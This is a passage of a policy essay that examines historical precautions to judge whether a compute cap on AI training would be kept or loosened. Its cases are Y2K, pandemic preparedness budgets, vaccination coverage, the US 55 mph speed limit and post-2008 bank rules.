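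He also noticed that similar organisations spent very different amounts. His local water company was spending about £30 million, and a similar one in the north of England about 1 percent of that. British companies such as BT and Unilever had nine-figure budgets, while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. The uneventful date suggests that the low spenders judged the risk more accurately.

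The evidence therefore supports repairing the central systems of banks and other large organisations, correcting faults in products with many users, and testing equipment where a wrong date could hurt people. It does not support the campaigns aimed at small businesses, the checks on household appliances, or replacing equipment that only needed its clock reset. Quiggin accepted from the start that a few critical systems needed advance repairs, and Thomas accepts that there was exaggeration, so they disagree mainly about how much of the work was needed. Nobody has worked out how much of the $300 billion to $500 billion was spent on each kind of work.

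The work also had side effects. Many companies learned for the first time what computer systems they owned, and replaced old ones. But an Australian utility that had rushed to install new software could no longer send accurate bills and ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. At the Pentagon, a faulty Y2K repair stopped the processing of satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

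### How opinion moved afterwards

The publisher CMP Media surveyed 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in 2000, and 63 percent said Y2K had been mostly hype. Organisations had planned to run Y2K programmes for years but closed them within months. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 treated it as an unfounded scare or as a boom in equipment sales that had ended in a slump.

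This looks like the prevention paradox, but the survey does not show how many people were mistaken. Someone who called Y2K mostly hype could have been right about household appliances and wrong about banks. Closing the programmes early was reasonable too, because little risk remained once the other critical dates in 2000 had passed without trouble. Some experts had warned about these dates, especially 29 February, because programmers might have forgotten that 2000 was a leap year.

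Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, noted how little discussion there was of whether the Y2K spending had been justified. The usual answer was that it had been worth it to be on the safe side. They added that the corporations and governments that championed Y2K precautions routinely opposed similar caution over global warming. Anderson had wondered on his web page whether company bosses would lose their jobs for following over-prudent legal advice. Quiggin later saw no lawsuits or other attempts to hold anyone responsible for overspending.

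Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about dangers such as climate change. He regards Y2K as a near miss that should have changed how the industry designs software, and thinks the success of the repairs may be one reason so little changed.

Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software engineering at University College London, took the opposite view. In the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, he compared the people who claimed credit for the quiet new year to a man selling tiger repellent on a London high street: "No-one who bought my tiger repellent has been hurt." He said that computer systems fail every day and that nobody had checked whether more failed than usual that January. His criticism is fair when aimed at officials whose only proof was the quiet date, but Chrysler and the Swedish utility had seen their systems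 fail. In the same article, Anderson said that without preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", but that most of the damage would have been minor and easy to repair.

In *Y2K*, a blog post written twenty-five years after the date, Quiggin observed that "no one much has changed their mind". Programmers in large organisations remembered a huge, successful effort, while small-business owners remembered a false alarm, and both memories could be accurate.

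### Y2K in the AI debate of 2026

As public alarm about AI grew in 2026, commentators from different political camps compared it to Y2K. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepted that the bug was real but argued that fear had set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations were now profiting from anxiety about AI. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, suspected that somebody had planned the alarm but admitted he had no direct proof. In November, Smith (2026) made the comparison in the headline of another opinion piece, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*.

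People who worry about AI also cite Y2K. *Y2K*, an undated post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, is subtitled "Successful Practice for AI Alignment". It draws on Thomas's lecture and presents the repairs as an example of international coordination "that we should wish to repeat". But Bryan (2026) argues in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, a post on a personal blog, that Y2K was the easier problem because it had a deadline and a known fix, and nobody wanted the bug, whereas millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful. The newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan used the comparison in 2023 to make AI sound more serious, but her title, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, implies that Y2K was a false alarm.

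These writers mostly take one reading of Y2K for granted and apply it to AI. But AI could still be dangerous even if the sceptics are right that most Y2K spending was wasted, and if the repairs did prevent serious failures, it does not follow that a compute cap would prevent a catastrophe. Y2K does show that people can exaggerate a real danger, which later makes it easier to dismiss the part that was true. Supporters of a cap would take the same risk if they predicted disaster by a particular year.

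### Where the comparison breaks down

Y2K had a known date. Once it had passed, the danger was largely over, most of the repairs needed no further political support, and nobody could profit from undoing them. A compute cap would have to survive repeated reviews while developers who wanted to train larger models pressed for a higher limit. Y2K is therefore evidence of how people judge a precaution afterwards, but not much evidence of whether governments would abandon one they still needed.

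The Y2K faults were also known. An engineer could set a clock forward, watch a system fail and then set the clock back. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a model above the cap, because that would mean training it, and quiet years under the cap don't show what such a model would do. Most Y2K failures could also wait for a repair, so it was sensible for small firms to fix things after they broke, but that would be a poor policy for a catastrophe that nobody could undo.

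Y2K also had an imperfect comparison group, which a global cap would lack. Italy mostly put its own computers at risk by preparing late, so other countries could watch what happened. A country that stayed outside the cap and trained larger models could show that the limit was too strict, but the test would expose everyone else to the danger.

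## Pandemic preparedness between outbreaks

Infectious diseases recur, so they can show whether people keep up a precaution for decades, which a one-time event like Y2K cannot. Governments have repeatedly prepared for an epidemic, let the preparations lapse and then needed them again. Researchers can follow each round through budgets and vaccination records.

### Panic and neglect

Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, popularized the usual name for this pattern, the "cycle of panic and neglect." After an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, Kim told an audience in Oxford that the world was not ready for another outbreak on that scale, according to *Pandemic response a cycle of panic and neglect, says World Bank president*, from the development news site Devex. Only two donors still supported the bank's new fund for pandemic emergencies.

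American spending followed the same course after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Congress appropriated $2.9 billion in 2002 to prepare for biological attacks, including $135 million for hospitals, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Fed up-and-down budgeting after 9/11 undercut hospital preparedness*. The hospital programme grew to about $515 million in 2003 and then shrank for most of the next sixteen years. California's spending on public health emergencies, most of it federal money, fell by more than half within two years of the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to the state's budget for its *Department of Public Health* (2011). The World Health Organization (WHO) cut its budget for outbreaks and crises just before the Ebola outbreak.

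| Budget | Earlier figure | Later figure | Next major emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital preparedness programme | $515 million (2003) | $265 million (2019) | COVID-19, 2020 |
| WHO outbreak and crisis response | $469 million (2012–13) | $228 million (2014–15) | Ebola, 2014 |
| California emergency preparedness | $231 million (2009–10) | $110 million (2011–12, proposed) | COVID-19, 2020 |

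Adjusting these amounts for inflation would make all three declines steeper. The figures also include some spending that was bound to be temporary, since a state that has bought vaccine for one pandemic does not need to buy it again the next year.

Governments spend much less on pandemic preparedness than experts think they should. *Financing for pandemic preparedness* (Duran Fernandez, 2024) cites a WHO and World Bank estimate that the world needs to invest $31.1 billion a year. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts actual investment at around $10 billion a year and the economic losses from pandemics in the trillions.

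COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the pattern seems to be continuing. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to check on countries' readiness, concluded in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. Development aid has fallen to a level last seen in 2009. Vaccines for the viral disease mpox took almost two years to reach the poor countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The board wants a permanent independent monitor, because its own mandate ends in 2026.

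WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, which WHO calls the first of its kind. Countries cannot sign it yet because they have not finished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that come from studying them. They missed a May 2026 deadline and now aim for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September, one of the agreement's original architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, 2026). By mid-November, negotiators reported considerable progress on the annex (News.at, 2026). The United States, which had been WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026.

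Panic and neglect differs from the prevention paradox. After Ebola and COVID-19, nobody could claim that the danger had been imaginary, and preparations had not prevented the disaster, but interest still faded because other problems were more pressing. For supporters of a compute cap, this means that even a catastrophe everyone remembers may not protect a budget for long. Raising the cap would be harder than cutting a budget line, because it would take a decision that others could see and oppose, but the money to enforce the cap could lapse as quietly as preparedness funding.

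### California's mobile hospitals and ventilators

In 2006, while H5N1 avian influenza was killing people in Asia, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proposed that California spend $400 million on preparing for health emergencies. The plan, described in the California Department of Finance's *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006), included 7,183 ventilators, which would have doubled the number in the state. Officials conceded that they could not predict whether H5N1 would ever spread easily between people, but argued that the same equipment would help in other disasters.

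The state bought less than this, but it still spent $200 million on a stockpile that included 50 million masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and three 200-bed mobile hospitals, Levine (2020) reports in *Governors were warned of a pandemic years ago, told to stockpile*. The hospitals cost $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*.

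By 2011 California had a deficit of about $26 billion, and its new governor, Jerry Brown, was looking for savings. The California Governor's Budget (2011) ended the $1.7 million a year that the state spent on storing and maintaining the hospitals, about one dollar in every 15,000 of the deficit. Brown also proposed to stop spending $5.8 million a year on looking after $166 million worth of beds and equipment, according to HealthLeaders' *CA may auction off field hospital gear* (2011). It is unclear whether the $5.8 million includes the $1.7 million.

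Legislators of both parties agreed to the cut, though at least one warned against it at the time. In *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), state Assembly member Lowenthal urged her colleagues to look closely at what the recession had done to disaster preparedness before they wasted the investment. But no disaster had required the mobile hospitals since the state bought them. Officials considered leasing two of them to other governments, allowing a week instead of three days to set them up, or shipping them to Haiti. In the Idyllwild Town Crier's *State stores emergency mobile hospitals* (2013), a state senator complained that the next budget still had no plan to pay for them and that the only one in Southern California had been moved away to save money.

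When COVID-19 reached California in 2020, the state had given most of the equipment to hospitals and local health agencies. Its reserve still held 21 million N95 masks, but they had expired and were suitable only for low-risk work, according to Capital & Main's *Gear and Garments* (2020). Governor Gavin Newsom said the state needed 10,000 more ventilators and nearly 70,000 more hospital beds, KFF Health News reported in *California hospitals face surge with proven fixes and some hail marys*.

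The old stockpile would have covered only about a quarter of the extra ventilators and less than 1 percent of the extra beds. The predicted surge also did not arrive that spring, and in early April California sent 500 ventilators to the national stockpile to help New York and other states, as Chen (2020) describes in *Controversy in California after governor sends 500 ventilators back to national stockpile*. The mobile hospitals had not disappeared either. In *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California*, an interview published by the federal preparedness service ASPR TRACIE, the doctors who ran the state's response recall dividing the three hospitals into parts and sending the tents to many hospitals that needed room for emergency patients.

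The mask shortage did more damage. N95 masks that normally cost $1.27 were selling for $5.90, when they were available at all. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that an adequate supply of protective equipment would have prevented nearly 21,000 COVID-19 cases and dozens of deaths among essential workers.

A rough calculation suggests that the 2011 decision was more reasonable than it looks if only masks are considered. Storing them for nine years at $5.8 million a year would have cost about $52 million, and replacing 50 million expired masks once would have cost another $64 million at normal prices. Buying the same masks at the 2020 price would have cost $295 million. Keeping the stockpile for its masks was therefore worth the money only if the chance of a pandemic within nine years was above about 40 percent. The case for keeping it is much stronger once the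 calculation includes the other equipment, the infections the stockpile could have prevented, and the fact that many buyers could get no masks at any price. The state could also have avoided most of the replacement cost by passing older masks to hospitals before they expired and buying new ones, as Taiwan does.

The recession explains why California cut the programme in 2011, but a commentator at the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, asked why the state did not restore the stockpile when its revenue recovered. Part of the answer may be that leaving the stockpile unfunded required no new decision. Levine's interviewees say that governors changed, officials turned their attention to wildfires and shootings, and many states assumed that the federal government would supply whatever they lacked. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward relief but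 not preparedness suggests that a governor would have gained little by restoring it.

California then built up its stockpile and cut it back again. In July 2020 Newsom set a target of 100 million N95 masks, and the state spent $15.6 billion, much of it federal money, on its direct pandemic response. In *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*, KFF Health News reports that the state's supplies filled 52 football fields at their peak and about 12.5 by November 2024. The state had cut funding for protective equipment by a third and planned to take nearly $40 million over four years from a $175 million disaster stockpile.

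This second decline was much gentler. The remaining 101 million masks exceeded the recommended 90-day supply by 26 million, so some of the reduction was sensible. A state law passed in 2020 also requires hospitals to keep their own three-month supply, and ending that requirement would take a new law.

### Two influenza scares

Governments sometimes prepare for a pandemic that turns out to be small or never comes. In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million for the program.

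Vaccination began in October, and about 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials stopped the programme. Some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one additional case per 100,000 people, so perhaps 450 in all. The virus never spread significantly beyond Fort Dix.

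The vaccine does not explain the absence of a pandemic, because the virus had already failed to spread for seven months before vaccination started. Unlike quiet years under a compute cap, those months showed what happened without protection. An easily transmissible virus would probably have caused visible outbreaks, including during the southern hemisphere's winter.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written for the US health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding in March 1976 both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, when they could have made it, stored it and waited for evidence of an outbreak. They did not fault officials for taking the virus seriously. Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist on the government's advisory committee, had asked what evidence would lead the programme to stop, and his colleagues never settled on an answer.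 This criticism would be sound whatever the virus had done. It also applies to a compute cap, because governments that have not agreed in advance what would justify changing the cap will argue about that under pressure.

The second scare involved a virus that did spread. WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza (swine flu) in June 2009. European governments ordered large amounts of vaccine. France bought 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Its rapporteur, the British MP Paul Flynn, also objected that WHO had kept its expert advisers' names secret, so outsiders could not check whether they had ties to drug companies.

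Flynn was right about the secrecy. WHO published the names only after the emergency was over. Weeks before the declaration, it had also confused the public by removing from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. Its formal criteria depended on how widely a virus had spread, and it had no good way of telling people how severe the disease was.

The claim that the pandemic had been trivial was weaker. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated about 284,000 deaths in the first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). Four fifths of the dead were under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people. Even so, the virus was far milder than governments had feared, and in most countries the vaccine arrived too late to account for much of the difference.

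Fineberg, who had evaluated the 1976 programme, also chaired the independent committee that reviewed WHO's handling of 2009. In 2011 the committee reported that it found no sign of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, though it agreed with critics about the secrecy and the lack of a measure of severity. It also warned that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic. The complaints about waste had more effect on budgets than this warning did, and WHO's funding for outbreaks halved soon afterwards. In 2014 WHO waited until August to declare an international emergency over Ebola, about seven weeks after the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had called the epidemic out of control. Some observers suspected that the accusations of overreaction in 2009 had made WHO's leaders hesitate, though staff cuts and the reluctance of the affected governments also played a part.

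### COVID-19 and the deaths that did not happen

The term "prevention paradox" became widely known in Germany in spring 2020. German authorities banned large events, closed schools in mid-March and forbade most meetings of more than two people from 23 March. Hospitals in northern Italy had run out of intensive-care beds, but German hospitals coped. Christian Drosten, a virologist who advised the German government, told the *Guardian* in April that Germans saw hospitals with room to spare and did not understand why their shops had to close. He called this the prevention paradox and said that "for many Germans I'm the evil guy who is crippling the economy."

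Sceptics pointed to the reproduction number, which is the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. Estimates from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, showed it falling to about 1 just before the ban on meetings took effect. Defenders of the restrictions replied that the earlier closures had already begun to work. Many people had also started avoiding one another without being told to, which made it hard to say how much the law had added.

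Flaxman and colleagues (2020), at Imperial College London, tried to measure this in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, which covered eleven countries up to 4 May 2020. Since few people could get a test, they worked backwards from recorded deaths to estimate how many people had caught the virus some weeks earlier. Their model let the reproduction number change whenever a government introduced a measure, such as closing schools or ordering a lockdown. They estimated that lockdowns cut transmission by 81 percent and that all the measures together averted about 3.1 million deaths.

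Critics argued that the model's assumptions produced both results. Transmission in the model could change only on the dates of government measures, so the effects of voluntary changes in behaviour were counted as effects of those measures. In a reply published in *Nature* later in 2020, Soltesz and colleagues pointed to Sweden, where the epidemic slowed without a lockdown. Because the model included an additional effect for the last measure in each country, it estimated a very large effect for Sweden's ban on public events, although the same kind of ban seemed to achieve almost nothing elsewhere. Chin and colleagues (2021) showed that a similar model using mobility data attributed little of the benefit to lockdowns.

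The figure of 3.1 million depends even more heavily on the assumption by Flaxman and colleagues that, without government action, the reproduction number would have stayed at its initial level of about 3.8. At that level, an epidemic eventually infects about 97 percent of people. The eleven countries have about 375 million inhabitants, so if 0.9 percent of those infected die, the result is about 3.3 million deaths. This calculation comes close to the published estimate without using any information about lockdowns.

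If people's own caution had brought the reproduction number down to 1.5, about 58 percent would eventually have caught the virus and about 2 million would have died, most of them after the study ended. Flaxman and colleagues said in the paper that their scenario was illustrative and that people would have changed their behaviour anyway, but many news reports left that out.

Other researchers reached very different figures, partly because they compared lockdowns with something other than uncontrolled spread. In *Did Lockdowns Work?*, Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023) pooled earlier studies and concluded that compulsory measures in the spring of 2020 had reduced deaths by only about 3 percent compared with voluntary recommendations. Critics disputed how they chose and weighted the studies. Still, uncontrolled spread could have killed millions even if laws added little to what frightened people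 would have done by themselves.

Comparisons between countries help a little in estimating how many deaths restrictions prevented. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had recorded more than 500 deaths per million people, compared with about 100 in Denmark and about 50 in Norway, which had both imposed early lockdowns. Over the following two years, however, Sweden's total of excess deaths was among the lowest in Europe. The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that COVID-19 was harmless, but it doesn't settle how many lives each restriction saved. Scientists can estimate avoided harm more confidently when they understand the mechanism well and it depends much less on human behaviour, as with the ozone layer.

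Governments reviewing a compute cap would have less evidence than Flaxman's team had. COVID-19 had already killed people, so researchers knew roughly how deadly it was and how fast it spread. An estimate of the deaths averted by a cap would rest almost entirely on its assumptions, and opponents could easily point this out.

Germany's second wave also showed that some people had concluded too much from the first. The country had recorded about 9,300 deaths by the end of August 2020. In October the leaders of the federal states resisted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls for tighter rules, and a strict lockdown began only in mid-December. By the end of February 2021, recorded deaths had reached about 70,000. The mild first wave was probably one reason for the delay, along with the burden of the restrictions and weariness.

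### Whooping cough in Britain

Whooping cough vaccination in Britain went through high coverage, a loss of confidence, an epidemic and recovery. The disease, also called pertussis, causes long fits of coughing and can kill babies. Before routine vaccination began in 1957, doctors in England and Wales reported more than 120,000 cases in an average year.

In 1974 three doctors at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, described 36 children who had developed neurological illness after receiving the whooping cough vaccine, some with lasting brain damage. Newspapers and television covered the story, and parents campaigned for compensation. Gordon Stewart, a professor of public health in Glasgow, argued that the vaccine gave little protection and that deaths from whooping cough had been falling long before it was introduced. He was right about the earlier fall in deaths, which came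 from better living conditions and medical care. Many family doctors shared the doubts and stopped recommending the vaccine.

The table uses figures from the British government's immunisation handbook, known as the Green Book, and official notifications for England and Wales.

| Year | Children vaccinated | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1957 | No routine programme | Over 120,000 a year |
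| 1972 | About 80% | 2,069 |
| 1978 | About 30% | Over 65,000, with 12 deaths |
| 1992 | Over 90% | About 2,300 |

A second epidemic of similar size followed in the early 1980s. These epidemics were an imperfect test of Stewart's claim, because doctors may have reported more cases once the disease was in the news. *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (Gangarosa et al., 1998) found that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in Hungary, East Germany, Poland and the United States, which kept their vaccine coverage high, than in countries where campaigns against the vaccine had disrupted coverage.

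A national study published in 1981 put the risk of lasting brain damage at about one in 310,000 doses. That estimate may have been too high, and in 1988 an English judge ruled that the evidence did not show that the vaccine could cause permanent damage. Confidence returned slowly, and coverage did not pass 90 percent until the early 1990s.

Vaccination coverage can fall even when parents misunderstand nothing. Suppose a parent believes the vaccine seriously harms one child in 100,000, and that whooping cough does comparable harm to one in 1,000 of the children who catch it. Vaccination is then worthwhile for that child only if the chance of catching the disease without it is above 1 percent. When nearly everyone else is vaccinated, the chance may be lower. Bauch and Earn proved a general version of this result in *Vaccination and the theory of games* (2004). If parents consider only their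 own child and see any risk in a vaccine, voluntary vaccination cannot reach the level that eliminates a disease, because near that level an unvaccinated child is very unlikely to catch it.

A compute cap would create less temptation to free-ride than vaccination does. A parent who refuses a vaccine relies on other people's vaccinated children to block the infection. A country that trained a dangerous model would get no protection from its neighbours' restraint, so it would have to believe that its own model was harmless.

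In most countries that kept vaccinating against whooping cough, parents saw almost no cases for decades, yet coverage stayed high. Clinics sent reminders, doctors gave the injection at routine visits, and American schools required it. A precaution can therefore last even when its benefits are invisible. In Britain, coverage collapsed after an apparent harm from the vaccine gave people a reason to reconsider it.

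### Measles, and lessons that come too late

Part of this cycle is now repeating with measles. The United States declared the disease eliminated in 2000, meaning it no longer spread there continuously. The share of American children starting school with both doses of the vaccine fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. Stopping measles from spreading takes about 95 percent coverage. In 2025 the country had more than 2,200 confirmed cases, the most in over thirty years, and three people died, none of whom was known to have had the vaccine. Canada had more than 5,000 cases and lost its elimination status that November.

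The vaccine's success is only one cause of the fall in measles vaccination. The pandemic also interrupted routine appointments, and quarrels over COVID-19 vaccines spread to older ones. Still, few American parents, or even young doctors, had ever seen a case of measles, which must have made the vaccine easier to refuse. Vaccination rates are far lower in some communities than the national average, and outbreaks begin there.

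When vaccination lapses, the disease returns and people see again why they wanted the vaccine. Dozens of people died in two epidemics after Britain's mistake in the 1970s, and parents, doctors and officials could then compare the disease with the vaccine and change their minds. The harm grew gradually, and the old vaccine still worked and was available to anyone who wanted it. A parent who had refused it could even recognize the mistake in time to protect a younger child.

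Governments that raised a compute cap past the danger point might not get a second chance. If the resulting catastrophe killed most people, nobody could restore the cap afterwards. Even if they could, a copy of a dangerous model might survive. This matters less to people who expect AI disasters to be limited and recoverable. If they are right, the world could set the cap by trial and error, as it has more or less done with vaccination, and a high cap would be easier to defend.

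Smaller AI accidents could also remind people why they had a cap, as epidemics remind them why they need pandemic preparedness. Judging by pandemic preparedness budgets, any increase in funding after each accident would probably start to shrink within a few years.

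## Limits that were loosened after working, and limits that held

Preparedness budgets and vaccination rates can fall without anyone deciding that they should, but raising a compute cap would take a formal decision. Closer precedents are limits that governments wrote into a law or treaty and later reviewed. If the argument that a successful cap will be raised too early is right, governments will tend to loosen such limits once they have worked, whether or not the danger has passed.

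American officials loosened a national speed limit, safety rules for mid-sized banks, restrictions on genetic engineering and controls on the export of powerful computers. Meanwhile, the treaty that protects the ozone layer became stricter, and a ban on commercial whaling has lasted for forty years. These six cases were hand-picked, so they can show why limits change but not how often governments loosen limits they still need.

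### The 55 mph speed limit

In January 1974, after Arab oil producers had cut off supplies the previous October, Congress introduced a national speed limit to save fuel. The law threatened to withhold up to 10 percent of federal highway money from any state that allowed driving above 55 miles per hour (89 km/h). It was due to expire in June 1975. But road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, according to Segal (1987) of the Congressional Research Service. People were also driving less because petrol was short, but safety experts gave the speed limit most of the credit, and in December 1974 Congress voted to make it permanent.

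Congress later asked the National Academy of Sciences to measure the limit's benefits. In 1984 the academy's panel estimated that the limit had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in its first year and was still preventing 2,000 to 4,000 a year. The panel also found that motorists spent an extra billion hours a year on the road, or about 40 years of travel for each life saved. The average victim would have lived another 41 years, so each year of life saved took roughly one extra year of driving. On rural interstates, the long-distance highways outside towns, saving a life took about four times as much travel time as on other roads. The panel wanted to keep the limit almost everywhere but could not agree about rural interstates, and left that choice to Congress.

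The speed limit is a good example of Rose's paradox. The United States had about 150 million licensed drivers, and on average each gave up six or seven hours a year to remove a risk of death of about one in 50,000. In a 1986 Gallup poll, 66 percent favoured the limit, down from 73 percent in 1974, but only 17 percent said they obeyed it all the time. States could lose money if fewer than half of their drivers complied, and some reportedly placed their speed detectors on steep uphill stretches.

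Pressure for change came from smaller groups with more at stake. Truckers, whose income depended on how quickly they delivered loads, went on strike in 1983 and demanded repeal. Westerners complained about driving slowly across hundreds of miles of open country, and in 1985 and 1986 members of Congress from western states sponsored seven of the eight bills to change the limit.

In 1986, negotiators from the House of Representatives offered a compromise. A state could raise its limit if it banned radar detectors and could show that deaths had not risen on the faster roads, that 85 percent of drivers obeyed the new limit and that 65 percent wore seat belts. The Senate's negotiators refused. The next year, supporters of a higher limit attached it to a bill that states needed for highway construction, and the House approved the change by 217 votes to 206. States could now allow 65 mph on rural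 interstates, and 38 of them did so by the end of 1987. Congress repealed the national limit in 1995. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the same law ended the states' duty to report how fast people were driving. Officials therefore lost one of the records they would have needed to judge the effects.

Most researchers found that deaths rose after speed limits were raised. The government's road safety agency estimated that there were almost 2,000 more deaths between 1987 and 1990 than past trends implied. *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) attributed a 3.2 percent increase in road deaths to the higher limits that followed the 1995 repeal. *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) compared states from 1993 to 2017, adjusting for unemployment, seat-belt use and the share of young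 drivers. Each 5 mph increase in a state's top limit was associated with 8.5 percent more deaths per mile driven on interstates and freeways, and 2.8 percent more on other roads. Farmer estimated that 36,760 fewer people would have died if limits had stayed at their 1993 levels, equal to 3.8 percent of all road deaths in those years.

Some researchers dispute this. Chang, Carter and Chen concluded in 1991 that the extra deaths disappeared after about a year, once drivers had adjusted. Lave and Elias argued in 1994 that higher limits on interstates had let the police concentrate on more dangerous roads, and that the overall risk of dying had fallen by 3 to 5 percent. Lund and Rauch had already objected to this kind of argument, because rural interstates account for so few deaths that an increase there could easily go unnoticed in the national total. Farmer's estimate has weaknesses too. Almost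 two thirds of the extra deaths he estimated happened on roads other than interstates and freeways, although he measured only the highest limit in each state, which usually applies to an interstate. He also worked for a research institute that car insurers fund. The toll is uncertain, but the higher limits very likely caused some deaths.

The public would have had trouble noticing these deaths. American roads killed 41,817 people in 1995 and 41,945 in 2000, and ten years after the repeal the trade magazine FleetOwner reported in *Speed limit repeal still controversial* that deaths had stayed fairly level. Apart from the effect of speed limits, Farmer found that deaths per mile were falling by about 3 percent a year on interstates and freeways and 1.6 percent on other roads, so the harm from higher limits was that deaths did not fall as much as they otherwise would have. A limit's benefit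 can therefore stay hidden even after governments remove it, and opponents of the old speed limit could point to the level totals as proof that it had been useless.

However, the 1987 decision was not a clear case of the prevention paradox, because members of Congress had an official estimate of the lives saved. They still voted to allow faster driving on the roads where the limit added the most travel time for each life saved. That was a defensible judgement, though not everyone who bore the risk gained from it. Drivers keep the time they save, while other people bear some of the harm from accidents and pollution (van Benthem, 2015).

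### Rules for mid-sized American banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter safety standards for banking companies with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to hold more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), keep more assets they could quickly turn into cash, and undergo yearly stress tests, in which regulators estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. Hundreds of American banks failed after the crisis, but by 2015 failures had become rare, and no insured bank failed in 2018.

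Mid-sized banks complained that the rules were meant for the largest banks. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), urged senators to raise the asset threshold for the rules, arguing that his bank's business carried little risk. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, with some exceptions (DLA Piper, 2023). The bill passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with support from both parties. In 2019 the Federal Reserve wrote detailed rules that exempted banks like SVB from its main liquidity requirements.

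SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 by taking deposits from technology companies, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. With about $212 billion in assets, SVB would have been too small for some of the stricter rules, but the government judged its collapse serious enough to protect every depositor.

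Reviewers agree that SVB's managers were mainly to blame, but they disagree about the 2018 law. The Fed's first review, which its vice chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, blamed the looser rules and less assertive supervision. regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review as saying that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient.

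Much of the dispute is about the liquidity coverage ratio, which makes a bank hold enough easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed's reviewers calculated that SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the old requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The blog Jabberwocking argued that a 9 percent shortfall in one measure was hardly a sign that the bank would fail. The rule would also have treated some of the assets and deposits that got SVB into trouble fairly favourably, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. Customers tried to withdraw about four fifths of the bank's deposits in two days, far more than the rule assumes for a whole month. Still, a bank forced to keep more cash might not have needed to sell bonds at a loss, and the announcement of that sale set off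 the run.

The law also affected how closely examiners watched the bank. At the start of 2018, SVB's assets were just above the old $50 billion threshold, which Congress abolished that year. The Fed's inspector general found that staff then supervised SVB like a much smaller bank and spent fewer hours examining it between 2018 and 2020, while it was growing fast. But *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the law firm Davis Polk's comparison of the two reviews, stresses that the inspector general blamed the law only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. After that, examiners had the authority to act but used it too slowly.

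Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr and had voted for the 2019 rules, hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences to conduct a third review, which is under way. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June, senators asked about the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, the architect of those rules. In its first findings, in September 2026, Starling attributed the weak supervision to a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. The easing probably made SVB somewhat more fragile, but nobody can show that the bank would have survived without it. People who want looser rules can therefore read even a large failure as an argument for better supervision.

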